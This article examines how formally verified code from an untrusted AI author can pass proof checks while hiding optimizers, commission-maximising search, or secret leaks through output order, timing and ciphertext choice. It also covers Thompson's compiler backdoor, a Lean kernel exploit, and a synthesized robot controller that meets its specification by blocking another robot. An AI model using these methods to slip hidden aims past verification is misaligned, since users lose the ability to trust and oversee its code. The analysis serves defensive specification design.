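# Incomplete formal specifications and hidden optimizers in verified code

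## Formal proofs about programs, and what counts as an optimizer

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets its specification, which is a statement in formal logic of what the program must do. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Engineers have mostly used formal verification for small, critical pieces of software because the proofs take so much labour to write.

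A proof that a program meets its specification establishes nothing about what the specification leaves out. This is usually a minor worry when a careful colleague wrote the program, but a larger one when the author is an AI system that the user has no particular reason to trust. Language models now write programs together with proofs, and it would be convenient if users could rely on the proof instead of trusting the model. Could such a program pass the proof check and still contain a search process, gather resources or pursue a goal that nobody asked for? Could a better specification rule this out?

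### Preconditions and postconditions

A simple example is a program that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, its specification might read as follows.

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m in a
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the program runs. Here, the list `a` must have at least one element, because an empty list has no largest number. The `ensures` lines form the postcondition, which the result `m` must satisfy. No element of the list can exceed `m`, and `m` must be in the list. The caller has to make sure the precondition holds and can then rely on the postcondition.

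Both halves of the postcondition are needed. With only the first, a program could return the largest element plus one, and with only the second, it could return whichever element comes first in the list. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) uses the same task to show a worse mistake, a postcondition that accepts any result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes, and the verifier's proof is still correct because the program does meet that specification.

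A caller must therefore allow for every program that would meet the specification. Dafny applies this rule when it checks code that calls a method, ignoring the method's body and using only its preconditions and postconditions. The official Dafny guide gives the example of a method that computes the absolute value of a number, whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. Although the body is correct, Dafny cannot prove that the method returns 3 when given 3, because a method that always returned 0 would meet the same postcondition. The remedy is to strengthen the postcondition so that only the absolute value satisfies it.

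### What the checker does, and what the user still has to trust

Suppose the program for the largest number goes through the list and keeps the largest element so far in `m`. Its author supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that `m` is one of the elements seen so far and is at least as large as all of them. The proof must show that the invariant holds after the first element, that each further pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the list runs out. A tool can compute a single logical formula, the verification condition, from the code, the specification and the invariants. If this formula is true, the program is guaranteed to meet its specification.

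Dafny passes such formulas to an automatic solver. In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, the author (or software working for the author) constructs the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it. Finding a proof may take ingenuity and a lot of computing, but checking it is mechanical. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the design as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search", where a human, an automated tactic or an AI may do the search.

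So the user doesn't have to trust the author, but does have to trust some other things, which engineers call the trusted base. *Trust*, an online guide to Lean, reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of these things. To believe a theorem about a program, one must believe that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel has really checked the proof, and that the formal statement means what one takes it to mean. To rely on the running program, one must also trust the compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, and the operating system and hardware that execute them. If the compiler mistranslates the source code, the theorem is still true of that code, but the machine does something else.

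A proof about machine code is a proof about a mathematical model of a processor, and every such model omits something. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) reasoned about programs for the DEC Alpha processor using an abstract machine that left out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts. Those details were irrelevant to the property they wanted to prove, that a program accesses only the memory it is allowed to access. They would matter a good deal in a proof about how long a program runs, or what an observer could learn from its running time.

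The checker can fail too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory. The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report (de Moura, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, 2026). According to the release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make Lean accept any statement as a theorem, even under the strictest checking procedure that the manual recommends. A second, independently written checker did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in that checker.

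Developers can repair these faults once someone finds them, and additional independent checkers make them harder to exploit. But a gap in the specification remains even when every part of the trusted base works perfectly.

### Code from an untrusted author

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) uses the split between finding a proof and checking it to let a recipient accept programs from strangers. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, a set of formal rules for what counts as safe behaviour. The stranger writes the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient computes the verification condition from the delivered code, checks that the attached proof proves it, and only then runs the program. The recipient doesn't rely on the author's reputation or a cryptographic signature. If somebody alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the program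 still obeys the policy. The recipient has to trust a simple checking program and the soundness of its own policy.

The arrangement worked on small but real programs. Necula and Lee wrote packet filters, which inspect network traffic from inside the core of an operating system, where one stray write to memory can crash the whole machine. The proofs took one to three milliseconds to check and only had to be checked once, after which the filters ran without safety checks. According to Necula, they ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreted language that operating systems used for packet filtering.

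The recipient gets safety only as the policy defines it, and the policies in these experiments dealt mainly with memory and data types. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the postcondition is "true", which every result satisfies. A program under that policy may compute anything, for any purpose, as long as it stays within its permitted memory. They point out that the designer of a policy could also limit the use of resources, but such a limit applies only if the policy states it.

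The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as "malicious" and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for the strictest check. The "malicious" label indicates what precautions to take and is not a finding about any model. In the strictest check, the user writes the theorem in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, replays it through one or more checkers outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the user wrote. This process still assumes, among other things, that the human stated the theorem correctly.

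Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, introduced the term "vericoding" for having a language model write code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. They contrast it with vibe coding, in which a model writes code from a description in ordinary language, without a proof. In their experiments, the model received a specification and the definitions it depends on, and returned an implementation, a proof and any auxiliary lemmas. If the verifier rejected the result, the model received the error messages and could try again, with five attempts in total on most tasks. Between attempts it could change the program as well as the proof, for instance to make the program easier to prove correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the term somewhat differently, including the specification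 among the things the model has to make consistent.

In the narrower sense, a person supplies the specification, and part of the attraction is that they need not read anything else. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, recommends that human oversight shift from the implementation to the validity and completeness of the specification. That seems right, but oversight then depends heavily on completeness, because if nobody reads the code, anything the specification doesn't exclude can enter it unnoticed.

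### Optimizers

An incomplete specification might let an optimizer into verified code. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies and so on for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Their paper is about neural networks that come to run such a search as a result of training, but they also count ordinary planning algorithms as optimizers, so the definition also applies to conventional program code.

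By this definition, being an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure and is "not a property of its input-output behavior". Two programs that give directions in a town with 200 junctions illustrate this.

The first is a route planner, which stores a map with the travel time of every street. Given a start and a destination, it works outwards from the start, always extending the quickest partial route found so far, until it has the quickest route to the destination. The planner is an optimizer because it has a search space, the streets and their possible combinations, and an objective, total travel time, which it computes and compares at every step.

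The second program contains a table of 39,800 routes, one for every ordered pair of different junctions. Given a start and a destination, it looks up the route and prints it. It does not compare routes or represent travel times, so it is not an optimizer. Somebody presumably ran a search to fill in the table, but the program does not search when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a bottle cap, which holds water in because a human designer searched for a shape that would, although the cap itself does not search.

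If the planner generated the table, the two programs give the same answer to every question. Both meet the postcondition "the result is a route from start to destination, and no route is quicker", and a proof checker will accept a correct proof for either. But if someone removes a bridge from the planner's map, the planner finds another route, while the table keeps giving routes over that bridge until somebody rebuilds the table. This ability to adapt makes optimizers useful, but it also means that an optimizer with the wrong objective could do more damage than a fixed list of wrong answers.

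Most optimizers, such as route planners, chess programs and timetabling software, are harmless, and people want them. Taken literally, the definition also covers a program that returns the largest number in a list, which is one of several problems with it. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world, and they leave open whether search is either necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently.

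It also matters whether the specification calls for the optimizer. A specification that requires the quickest route strongly suggests a search and fixes its objective. If the specification requires only a valid route, a program could still search among the valid routes for ones that pass a particular shop. That search would be an embedded optimizer, meaning an optimizer inside a program whose specification does not call for it or does not fix its objective.

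### The program that passes the check

Suppose a user gives an AI a formal specification and asks for code that meets it. The AI is not itself an agent, and only returns a program and a proof. The proof is valid, the checker accepts it, and the user runs the program without reading it. The AI can then affect the world only through that program.

The program might contain a search that is not in the specification, as in the example of the shop. It might acquire more resources than the task needs, such as memory, processor time, network connections or copies of itself on other machines. Or it might pursue a goal, in the sense that it selects its outputs or side effects because they advance some objective other than the user's. These can occur separately. A program with a memory leak acquires resources without searching, while the route planner searches but takes no extra resources. A fixed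 list of instructions could serve its author's goal without any search, as the bottle cap serves its designer's.

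## What an input-output specification leaves open

A user who runs verified code without reading it knows only that it meets the specification. An untrusted author could have chosen any program that does, so what the author could have put into the code depends on how many such programs there are and how they differ.

### The set of satisfying programs

An input-output specification relates outputs to inputs and mentions nothing else. Write P(x) for its precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) for its postcondition on an input x and an output y. If p(x) is the output that program p returns for x, the satisfying programs are

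```
all p such that, for every input x:  P(x) implies Q(x, p(x))
```

*Interface Specifications*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, depicts the programs that satisfy a specification as a region inside the set of all programs. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a course text, uses the same picture to compare specifications. A stronger specification has a smaller region inside the weaker one's, and the implementer may deliver any program in the region of the specification they are given.

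The program appears in the formula only through its output, p(x). So two programs that return the same output for every input either both meet the specification or both fail it, whatever else they do. The specification leaves three things to the program's author: which permitted output to return, what effects the program has that the formula doesn't cover, and what it computes internally.

When a postcondition accepts more than one output for an input, the programmer can choose which one the program returns. An MIT course text gives the example of a function that finds a value in an array and returns its position. If the array is [7, 3, 7] and the value is 7, positions 0 and 2 are both correct, counting from zero. A program that searches from the front returns 0, and one that searches from the back returns 2. The text calls such a specification "underdetermined" to distinguish it from nondeterministic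 code, which may behave differently when run twice on the same input. Both search programs are deterministic because the programmer chose the search direction when writing the code.

A specification constrains the output even less when the input violates the precondition. In a CMU version of the same function, the precondition requires the value to occur exactly once. If the value occurs twice, or not at all, the function "may return anything".

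The formula can't constrain a program's effects, because it has no symbols for files, network messages, memory or elapsed time. MIT describes a function that should return the sum of the absolute values in an array. To save memory, its programmer overwrites each negative number with its absolute value before adding. Given [-5, -3, -2], the function correctly returns 10, but if another part of the program then computes the ordinary sum of the same array, it gets 10 instead of -10. The formula above gives no grounds for blaming the programmer, because it doesn't refer to the state of the array after the call. To rule out such changes, a specification needs an addition such as a frame condition, which lists everything the program may change.

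It is good practice for a specification to leave the internal computation open. MIT recommends declarative specifications, which describe the result, over operational ones, which describe the steps. Declarative specifications are usually shorter and clearer, and they let programmers switch to a faster algorithm later without affecting anyone who relies on the function. An untrusted author has the same freedom to choose the algorithm, so the route planner and the table of routes described earlier both meet the specification, although only the planner searches.

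### Sorting 100 records

Suppose a travel site uses a verified program to sort 100 hotel offers by price. The offers fall into 20 groups of five, with the same price within each group. The specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, sorted by price. This is the standard definition of sorting, which Henglein quotes in *what is a sorting function* from the algorithms textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein.

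The specification fixes where each group goes. The five cheapest offers must take the first five places, the next group the following five, and so on. Within a group, however, every order is equally sorted, and five offers have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Since the program can order each group independently of the others, the number of permitted outputs is

```
120^20  ≈  3.8 × 10^41
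log2(120^20)  =  20 × log2(120)  ≈  20 × 6.907  ≈  138 bits
```

This assumes that no two offers are identical in every detail, since swapping identical offers changes nothing. A bit is one yes-or-no decision, so the author can make the equivalent of 138 such decisions on every call. Fixing an arbitrary order of 100 different offers takes about 525 bits. The specification determines about 387 of these and leaves the rest to the author.

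The specification leaves open only the order of records with equal keys, so the amount of free choice depends on the data. If exactly two offers share a price and the others all differ, the choice is one bit. If all 100 offers have the same price, it is the full 525 bits. If no two records share a key, there is no choice. For the proof assistant Isabelle, *more lemmas on sorting and multisets (due to Thomas Sewell)* (2015) proves that in this case any sorted rearrangement of the input equals the output of Isabelle's own sorting function.

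Now suppose the author earns a commission from some of the hotels. The program could contain a formula that estimates how much commission an order of offers would earn, and return the permitted order with the highest estimate. If each group contributes to the total separately, a modern computer can easily find that order by ordering one group at a time, comparing 20 × 120 = 2,400 orders instead of all 10^41.

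The program is then an embedded optimizer, since the specification requires sorted offers and has no clause about commissions. Yet every list it returns is correctly sorted, and a proof of this would be valid. The same 138 bits could also carry a message, such as a 128-bit encryption key.

The obvious remedy is to add a tie rule: offers with equal prices keep the order they had in the input. Computer scientists call a sorting algorithm with this property stable. Isabelle (2018) states it formally, and in slightly simplified notation the definition reads

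```
for every key k:
  filter (key = k) output  =  filter (key = k) input
```

`filter (key = k)` picks out the records with key k and keeps them in their original order. For the hotel offers, the five that cost 80 euros must appear in the output in the same order as in the input, and likewise at every other price. The price order fixes which places each price group takes, and the tie rule fixes the order within each group. Only one output remains, so the program has log2(1) = 0 bits of free choice. The clause about rearranging the input becomes redundant, because every offer has a price and the tie rule doesn't allow the program to lose or add an offer at any price.

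The extra clause makes the proof harder. Sternagel (2011), in *Merge-Sort Implementation (and a question on induction_schema)*, reported that stability caused him some difficulties when he verified a sorting program in Isabelle. An author who wants a quick proof has a reason to prefer the looser specification, even without a hidden aim.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, turn the absence of free choice into a general requirement. In their language the programmer writes only specifications, and a language model writes the code and proofs in Dafny. Besides proving that the code is correct, the model must prove that the specification is unambiguous, which means

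```
for every input x and all outputs o1, o2:
  if P(x), Q(x, o1) and Q(x, o2), then o1 = o2
```

The proof must also show that every valid input has a permitted output, because otherwise a contradictory specification would pass. Sorting whole numbers meets the uniqueness requirement because two different whole numbers never tie. Sorting hotel offers by price alone would fail it without a tie rule. The specification for a Sudoku solver also needs a tie rule, since a partly filled grid can have several solutions. It requires the lexicographically least solution, which has the smaller digit in the first cell where it differs from any other solution.

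Henniger and colleagues argue that the model then has no leeway over what the program computes, so people almost never need to read the code. This seems right for outputs, if the specification expresses what the user wants and the verifier works. But the specification leaves running time open, and their own measurements show how much it can vary. They had two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, write verified solvers for the Sudoku specification and then make them faster. On the hardest set of puzzles, one solver took 0.13 seconds and the other 47.84, although the specification left neither any choice of answer. Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that a fully verified program could leak a secret through its running time, or be deliberately slow on certain inputs.

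The same holds for the hotel offers. With the tie rule in place, the program may still estimate commissions and search for the most profitable order, as long as it returns the stable one. The rule does not remove the embedded optimizer, but it prevents the search from influencing the list. The search can only matter if the program has some other way to act on the result, such as a network connection, a file or its own running time.

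### Arbitrary choices and pursued goals

A program can also favour some outputs without giving them a score. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that solves the user's problem only because doing so happens to serve those goals. Under different conditions, it might stop solving the problem and pursue its goals at the user's expense.

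In the discussion of his question, one reader proposed an example based on the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman has to visit a number of cities and return home by the shortest tour. A brute-force solver tries every tour and keeps the shortest. If the solver's author wants the salesman to visit a particular city first, they can make the program try the tours that begin with that city before the others.

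For example, the salesman can visit four cities, A, B, C and D, in 24 different orders. Suppose distances are the same in both directions and the shortest tour runs from home through A, C, B and D and back. The reverse tour, which begins with D, is equally short. If no other tour is as short, the postcondition "no tour is shorter" permits two outputs, which leaves one bit of free choice. The solver replaces its best tour so far only when it finds a strictly shorter one, so it returns whichever of the two it tried first.

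An author who wants the salesman to visit D first can therefore put the tours that begin with D at the front of the queue. This would not work for B, because neither of the shortest tours begins with B. The author's preference affects only choices that the user's specification leaves open, and it never makes the tour longer.

The example also fits an ordinary brute-force solver, which has to start somewhere. If a conscientious programmer writes one that tries the tours in alphabetical order, it will send the salesman to A first just as reliably. The reader who proposed the example also concluded that if favouring one acceptable solution over another is enough, nearly all deterministic algorithms could count as daemons. For any deterministic program, it is easy to invent an objective that gives the highest score to exactly the outputs the program returns, so saying that a program behaves as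 if it preferred those outputs doesn't distinguish it from any other.

Shortcuts can look like preferences too. Another example from the discussion is a program that must return a prime number between 10^100 and 10^200. There are about 2 × 10^197 such primes. But a programmer who wants a fast program might look only for Mersenne primes, which are one less than a power of two, and just two of these lie in the range. The program will then return one of two numbers out of an enormous supply, and the explanation is convenience. (That is little comfort to a user who needs a prime that nobody can guess.)

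Changing the circumstances is a better way to tell a pursued goal from an arbitrary tie-break than examining any single choice. Suppose a shop in D pays the author for early visits, and the program receives a list of such payments along with its map. The shop then closes and another opens in A. A solver that tries options in a fixed order keeps sending the salesman to D until somebody rewrites it, while a solver that pursues the payments switches to A by itself. The alphabetical solver ignores the shops but changes its answer if somebody renames the cities, which a solver that pursues payments would not do. If a program's choices keep serving the same end as the facts change, they are much harder to dismiss as accidents of the code.

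This test still can't show whether a program contains an optimizer for the hidden goal. The brute-force solver is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the objective it represents is the length of the tour. It favors D only because of the order in which it tries the tours. The preference is the author's, just as holding water is the aim of the bottle cap's designer. A different solver could score each tour by its length and then, among equally short tours, by whether it begins with D. This solver does represent the preference as an objective. If the two programs break the remaining ties in the same way, they return the same tour for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

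### Why the proof gives no warning

A proof that a program meets its specification need not establish how many other programs also meet it or how they behave. If one travel site receives an ordinary sorting program and another receives the program that maximizes commissions, the checker accepts a proof of the same postcondition for each. An easy proof is not a good sign either, since a looser specification generally leaves the author less to prove.

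This problem extends beyond specifications written carelessly by hand. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns that a specification may suffice to verify a particular implementation but still permit unintended behaviour or incorrect alternatives.

Determining whether a specification leaves a choice of outputs requires a proof about the specification itself. The unambiguity condition in *Djinnlang* is a theorem of this kind, because it involves two outputs and no program. If it fails, some input has two different permitted outputs, and anyone who finds such a pair can show it to the user and ask whether the difference matters.

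Another approach is to measure how much a specification constrains a program. *Spec-Harness* (2026) automates this, with separate measures of correctness and completeness for preconditions and for postconditions. It also discusses an earlier benchmark, FormalBench, which bases its completeness score on mutations. Mutation methods generally make small changes to a program and count how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. This is a sensible way to find missing conditions on the output, but an input-output specification can reject an altered program only if some valid input now gives a different output. Even a perfect input-output specification accepts a program with an added network message or unnecessary search if the outputs stay the same.

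### Wrong specifications and incomplete ones

Some gaps in a specification are mistakes. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* gives a postcondition for sorting that requires only that the elements be in order. A program can meet it by overwriting the data with the numbers 1 to n, so that [5, 3, 7] becomes [1, 2, 3]. No one who wanted the list sorted would accept this, so the specification is wrong. It can be fixed by also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

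Whether a gap in the specification matters can also depend on what the user needs. The tutorial for F*, a programming language designed for writing proofs about programs, includes a verified version of the sorting algorithm quicksort. F*'s *Case Study* describes its initial specification as intentionally a bit weak, because it allows the program to keep only one of several identical elements. Dropping duplicates may be welcome in a mailing list, but it is a serious error in a list of payments, where two customers may both have paid 50 euros.

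*Terminology and notation*, part of a data structures course at Chalmers and University of Gothenburg, points out that the sorting problem does not settle the order of records with equal keys, so it can have several solutions. For most purposes any of them will do, and a specification without a tie rule is then correct. It is incomplete only in that it leaves the order of ties to the program's author.

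This kind of gap is harder to notice. A reviewer can expose a wrong specification with a single bad output, such as [1, 2, 3] for [5, 3, 7]. For the hotel offers there may be no bad output, because each of the 3.8 × 10^41 permitted lists is acceptable on its own. The harm appears only over many lists, when the hotels that pay commission come first in their price groups day after day. A postcondition that relates one output to one input can't directly prohibit this pattern, but it can remove the choice that makes the pattern possible. To use it that way, the person who writes the specification has to ask whether every permitted output is acceptable and whether it matters who chooses among them.

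## Constructed programs that meet their specification and serve another aim

Since the 1980s, security researchers have built programs that meet their specification but serve another aim, to find out what a dishonest programmer could get past a check and what would prevent it. Later work on robot controllers produced another example, though no one involved was dishonest.

### Secrets in the order of a list

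In computer science, refinement is the step from a specification to a program that meets it. In the late 1980s Jacob showed that the programmer's choices in this step can reveal a secret. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) summarizes the result, usually called the refinement paradox: a program can correctly refine a specification and still lose the specification's security properties.

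Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, gives the paradox in one line of code. A program has a visible variable `v` and a hidden variable `h` of the same type. The specification is "set `v` to any value of that type", which reveals nothing about `h`. But `v := h`, which reveals the value of `h` to anyone who looks at `v`, is a correct implementation because that value is one of those permitted.

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, gives the example of an office email server. When an employee requests a list of his messages, the specification allows the server to return them in any order, because it is faster if it can use the order in which they are stored on disk. The server could therefore read his boss's messages, use them to decide how to order the employee's, and still meet the specification.

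For instance, the server could put the oldest message first if the boss has received mail from a certain law firm, and the newest first otherwise. The employee gets all of his messages either way, and a proof that the list is complete and contains nothing else would be valid. But if he knows the rule, he can tell whether his boss has heard from the firm whenever he checks his mail. As with the hotel offers, the order of a longer list could reveal far more than one fact.

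Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, assume a malicious developer who hides a trap in a program and delivers it with a machine-checked proof. In one of their examples, the specification of a login system lets an operation list the user accounts in any order. The developer adds a variable called `guess`. If the administrator's password, read as a number, is smaller than `guess`, the program sorts the accounts in ascending order, and otherwise in descending order. An attacker who can change `guess` between calls can halve the range of possible passwords each time, so about 20 calls are enough to find the password among a million possibilities.

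Not all of the traps leak secrets. One specification, written in the B method, describes an airlock with two doors and includes the invariant that the two doors are never open together. In B, an invariant has to hold before and after each operation, but not during it. The developer writes an operation that opens the first door and, if some secret condition holds, also opens the second door, waits, and locks the second door again before finishing. A reader who assumed the invariant always held would consider this airlock safe.

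The simplest remedy for the list of accounts is to require one particular order. Jaeger and Hardin call this impractical as a general defence, partly because no algorithm can decide for every specification whether it permits only one output. That objection seems weaker if the author has to prove uniqueness case by case, as *Djinnlang* requires. A less rigid remedy is to require the list to be a fixed function of the set of accounts. The developer can still choose the function, but the password can no longer affect the list. Jaeger and Hardin then show a program that meets this specification but waits 10 or 20 units of time depending on the password.

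Morgan instead changes what counts as a correct implementation. His method tracks a "shadow", the set of values the hidden variable could still have given what the observer has seen. Suppose `h` is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If `v` is chosen independently of `h`, all four values remain possible. After `v := h mod 2`, which reveals whether `h` is odd, two remain, and after `v := h` only one does. An implementation must produce a permitted result and must not leave the observer with a smaller shadow than the specification would, so both leaky programs fail. Setting `v` back to 0 doesn't help, because the observer has already seen the earlier value.

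The paper doesn't cover loops or concurrent programs, but it connects the method to noninterference, the property that secret data don't affect what an observer can see. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) formalizes this connection in a proof assistant and uses it to derive conditions for a secure refinement. According to *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), techniques designed for sequential programs can miss leaks in concurrent systems because they abstract away the intermediate steps.

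Some authors deny that there is a paradox. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) argues that the permissive specification was already insecure. If an adversary makes the choices that a specification leaves open, the specification has a property only if that property holds for every permitted choice, and here one permitted choice reveals the secret. Jaeger and Hardin also find the word "paradox" a little strong, because refinement preserves what a specification describes, and secrecy was never part of the description. When code comes from an untrusted author, it is safer to assume that an adversary makes the open choices, because a specification that allows emails in any order also allows the most harmful order.

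### Keys in random numbers

If encryption software always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could tell when somebody repeated a message. Many schemes therefore mix in a fresh random number, called the initialization vector, which is often sent openly with the ciphertext. The natural functional specification requires that decrypting a ciphertext with the right key return the original message. This requirement applies to every initialization vector, so it doesn't determine which one the program uses.

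*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studied what an attacker could do with this freedom. The paper followed press reports on how American and British intelligence agencies defeated internet encryption. In an algorithm-substitution attack, someone replaces the encryption program with a subverted version that also contains the attacker's key. The recipient's software stays the same and must still decrypt every message, or users would notice.

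The simplest attack encrypts the user's key with the attacker's key and sends the result in place of the random number. The result looks random to anyone without the attacker's key. The attacker takes it from the ciphertext, decrypts it to recover the user's key, and can then read everything else the user encrypts with that key. The program does this only once, because repeating the same "random" number would look suspicious. A variant sends one bit of the user's key at a time, together with the bit's position and some random padding, so it needs no record of what it has already sent. It leaks a 128-bit key in roughly 620 messages.

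These attacks need an initialization vector that the attacker can read. A more general attack works even when the random number never appears in the ciphertext. In effect, the subverted program does the following for each message:

1. It draws a random number and encrypts the message with it.
2. It uses the attacker's key to compute a single bit from the ciphertext, by means of a function whose results look random to everyone else.
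3. If this bit equals the next bit of the user's key, it sends the ciphertext. Otherwise it draws another random number and tries again.

About half of all random numbers work, so the program needs two attempts on average. The attacker computes one bit of the key from each ciphertext and has a full 128-bit key after 128 messages, whatever the user encrypts.

The theorem covers encryption schemes that use randomness and keep no memory between messages. Any such scheme has a subverted version that decrypts normally but leaks the key, and no practical test of the ciphertexts can distinguish it from the honest version, even if the tester knows the user's key. The proof assumes that the bit-producing function is good and that different random numbers give different ciphertexts. Seven bits of randomness are enough. *Mass-surveillance without the State* (Bellare, Jaeger and Kane, 2015) removed the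 second assumption and extended the attacks to all randomized schemes, using a subverted program that also needs no memory between messages.

A specification could require a random initialization vector, but users who see only the program's outputs cannot check whether the vector was random. A proof about the code might provide more assurance if the specification named the source of the random number and required the program to use it unaltered. A proof that messages decrypt correctly does not rule out subversion, because the subverted program also decrypts them correctly.

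Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway recommend encryption schemes with unique ciphertexts, which leave the program no choice of ciphertext. In such a scheme, for a given key, message and state of the recipient's software, the recipient will accept only one ciphertext as an encryption of that message. They prove that even an attacker who wrote the subverted program and holds its secret key can't tell its ciphertexts from honest ones, let alone extract a key from them. This is because the subverted program's ciphertexts still have to decrypt correctly, and only the honest ciphertext does.

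Making the honest program deterministic isn't enough, because the recipient might also accept ciphertexts that the program never sends. The scheme also can't simply drop the random number, because repeated messages would then be recognizable. Their example uses a counter instead. The sender encrypts the counter with the message and adds an authentication code, and the recipient checks both before moving to the next count. They also describe a way to convert many existing schemes to this form.

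If an encryption scheme has unique ciphertexts, an ordinary proof that every ciphertext decrypts to the right message also rules out leaks through the choice of ciphertext, because correct decryption is the condition their theorem needs. They note that the program could still leak information by varying when it sends its ciphertexts, or the attacker could subvert a different part of the protocol, such as a random number exchanged while two computers agree on a key.

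### A backdoor that no source code contains

Ken Thompson described an older trick in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It targets the compiler, which is itself a program. Programmers often compile a new version of a compiler with the previous one. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* sets out the trick in four steps. Suppose the attacker wants a backdoor in a program that checks passwords.

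1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that it recognizes the password program and silently inserts a backdoor when compiling it.
2. The attacker makes a further change, so that the compiler also recognizes its own source code and inserts both changes when compiling that.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it everywhere.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

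From then on, every copy of the password program built on these machines has the backdoor, and so does every new compiler built on them. A reviewer who reads the source code of both programs finds nothing wrong, because the evidence exists only in the machine code.

A verified compiler comes with a proof that every compiled program behaves the same way as its source code, for instance by giving the same outputs for the same inputs. Thompson's compiler violates this, because the compiled password program lets in an attacker whom its source code would have refused. So no valid proof of this property can exist for the compiler that actually runs.

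The theorem also covers a compiler that compiles itself. Here `src` is the compiler's source code, and `exe_0`, `exe_1`, `exe_2` and so on are successive executables, each built from `src` by the one before. The proof is by induction.

```
Theorem:    if an executable behaves as src describes, it turns
            every program p into a program that behaves like p
Base case:  exe_0 behaves as src describes
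Step:       exe_(n+1) = exe_n(src)
            If exe_n behaves as src describes, then by the theorem
            exe_(n+1) behaves like src too
```

So every version in the series preserves the behaviour of the programs it compiles. Proving the theorem takes specialized mathematics about programming languages, but one proof covers every round of self-compilation. If somebody edits the source code between rounds, the new code needs its own proof.

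The base case is easy to overlook. After the fourth step of Thompson's trick, the compiler's source code is clean, and a proof that `src` describes a correct compiler could be valid. But if the installed compiler builds `exe_0`, the backdoor is in `exe_0` and every later executable. The proof must therefore cover `exe_0` as well as its source code.

Few verified compilers can compile themselves. According to the essay, CakeML is probably the best-known one that does, with an accompanying proof. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler overall, compiles C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, so it can't compile its own source code. The author's project, Fiat Cryptography, compiles part of Rocq's language, but that part is too small to write the compiler in.

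Behaviour preservation excludes Thompson's backdoor, but it still lets a compiler choose among many correct translations of a source program, and compiler writers need that freedom to make programs faster. The essay describes a hypothetical verified compiler that serves many users who keep their source code confidential. It could choose among the correct translations of one user's program in a way that reveals another user's source code, much as the email server reveals the boss's inbox. If the theorem covers only inputs and outputs, a compiled program may also leak information through its running time even though the source program did not.

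### A robot that succeeds by blocking another

In reactive synthesis, an engineer states what a controller must achieve and what it may assume about its surroundings, and a tool constructs a controller that is correct by design. The specification has the form "if the assumption holds, then the goal is met", so it is true whenever the assumption is false.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows the consequences with two robots, A and B, in a small maze. The tool controls only A.

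```
 A's goal    middle    B's goal
 ========              ========
 B's goal    middle    A's goal
 (B starts)            (A starts)
```

The double lines are walls, so both robots must use the middle cells to get between the upper and lower rows. Each robot moves at most one cell at a time and cannot enter an occupied cell. A must keep visiting both of its goals forever. This would be impossible if B parked in the middle, so the specification assumes that B keeps visiting its own two goals forever. The engineer clearly intends A to wait until B has passed and then cross.

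The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy, in which A permanently blocks B. If B sets out for the upper row, A lets it pass, then drives to B's lower goal and stays there. If B doesn't set out at once, A parks permanently in the middle passage. Either way, B can never complete its rounds again. This makes the assumption false, so the specification is satisfied even though A also stops visiting its own goals.

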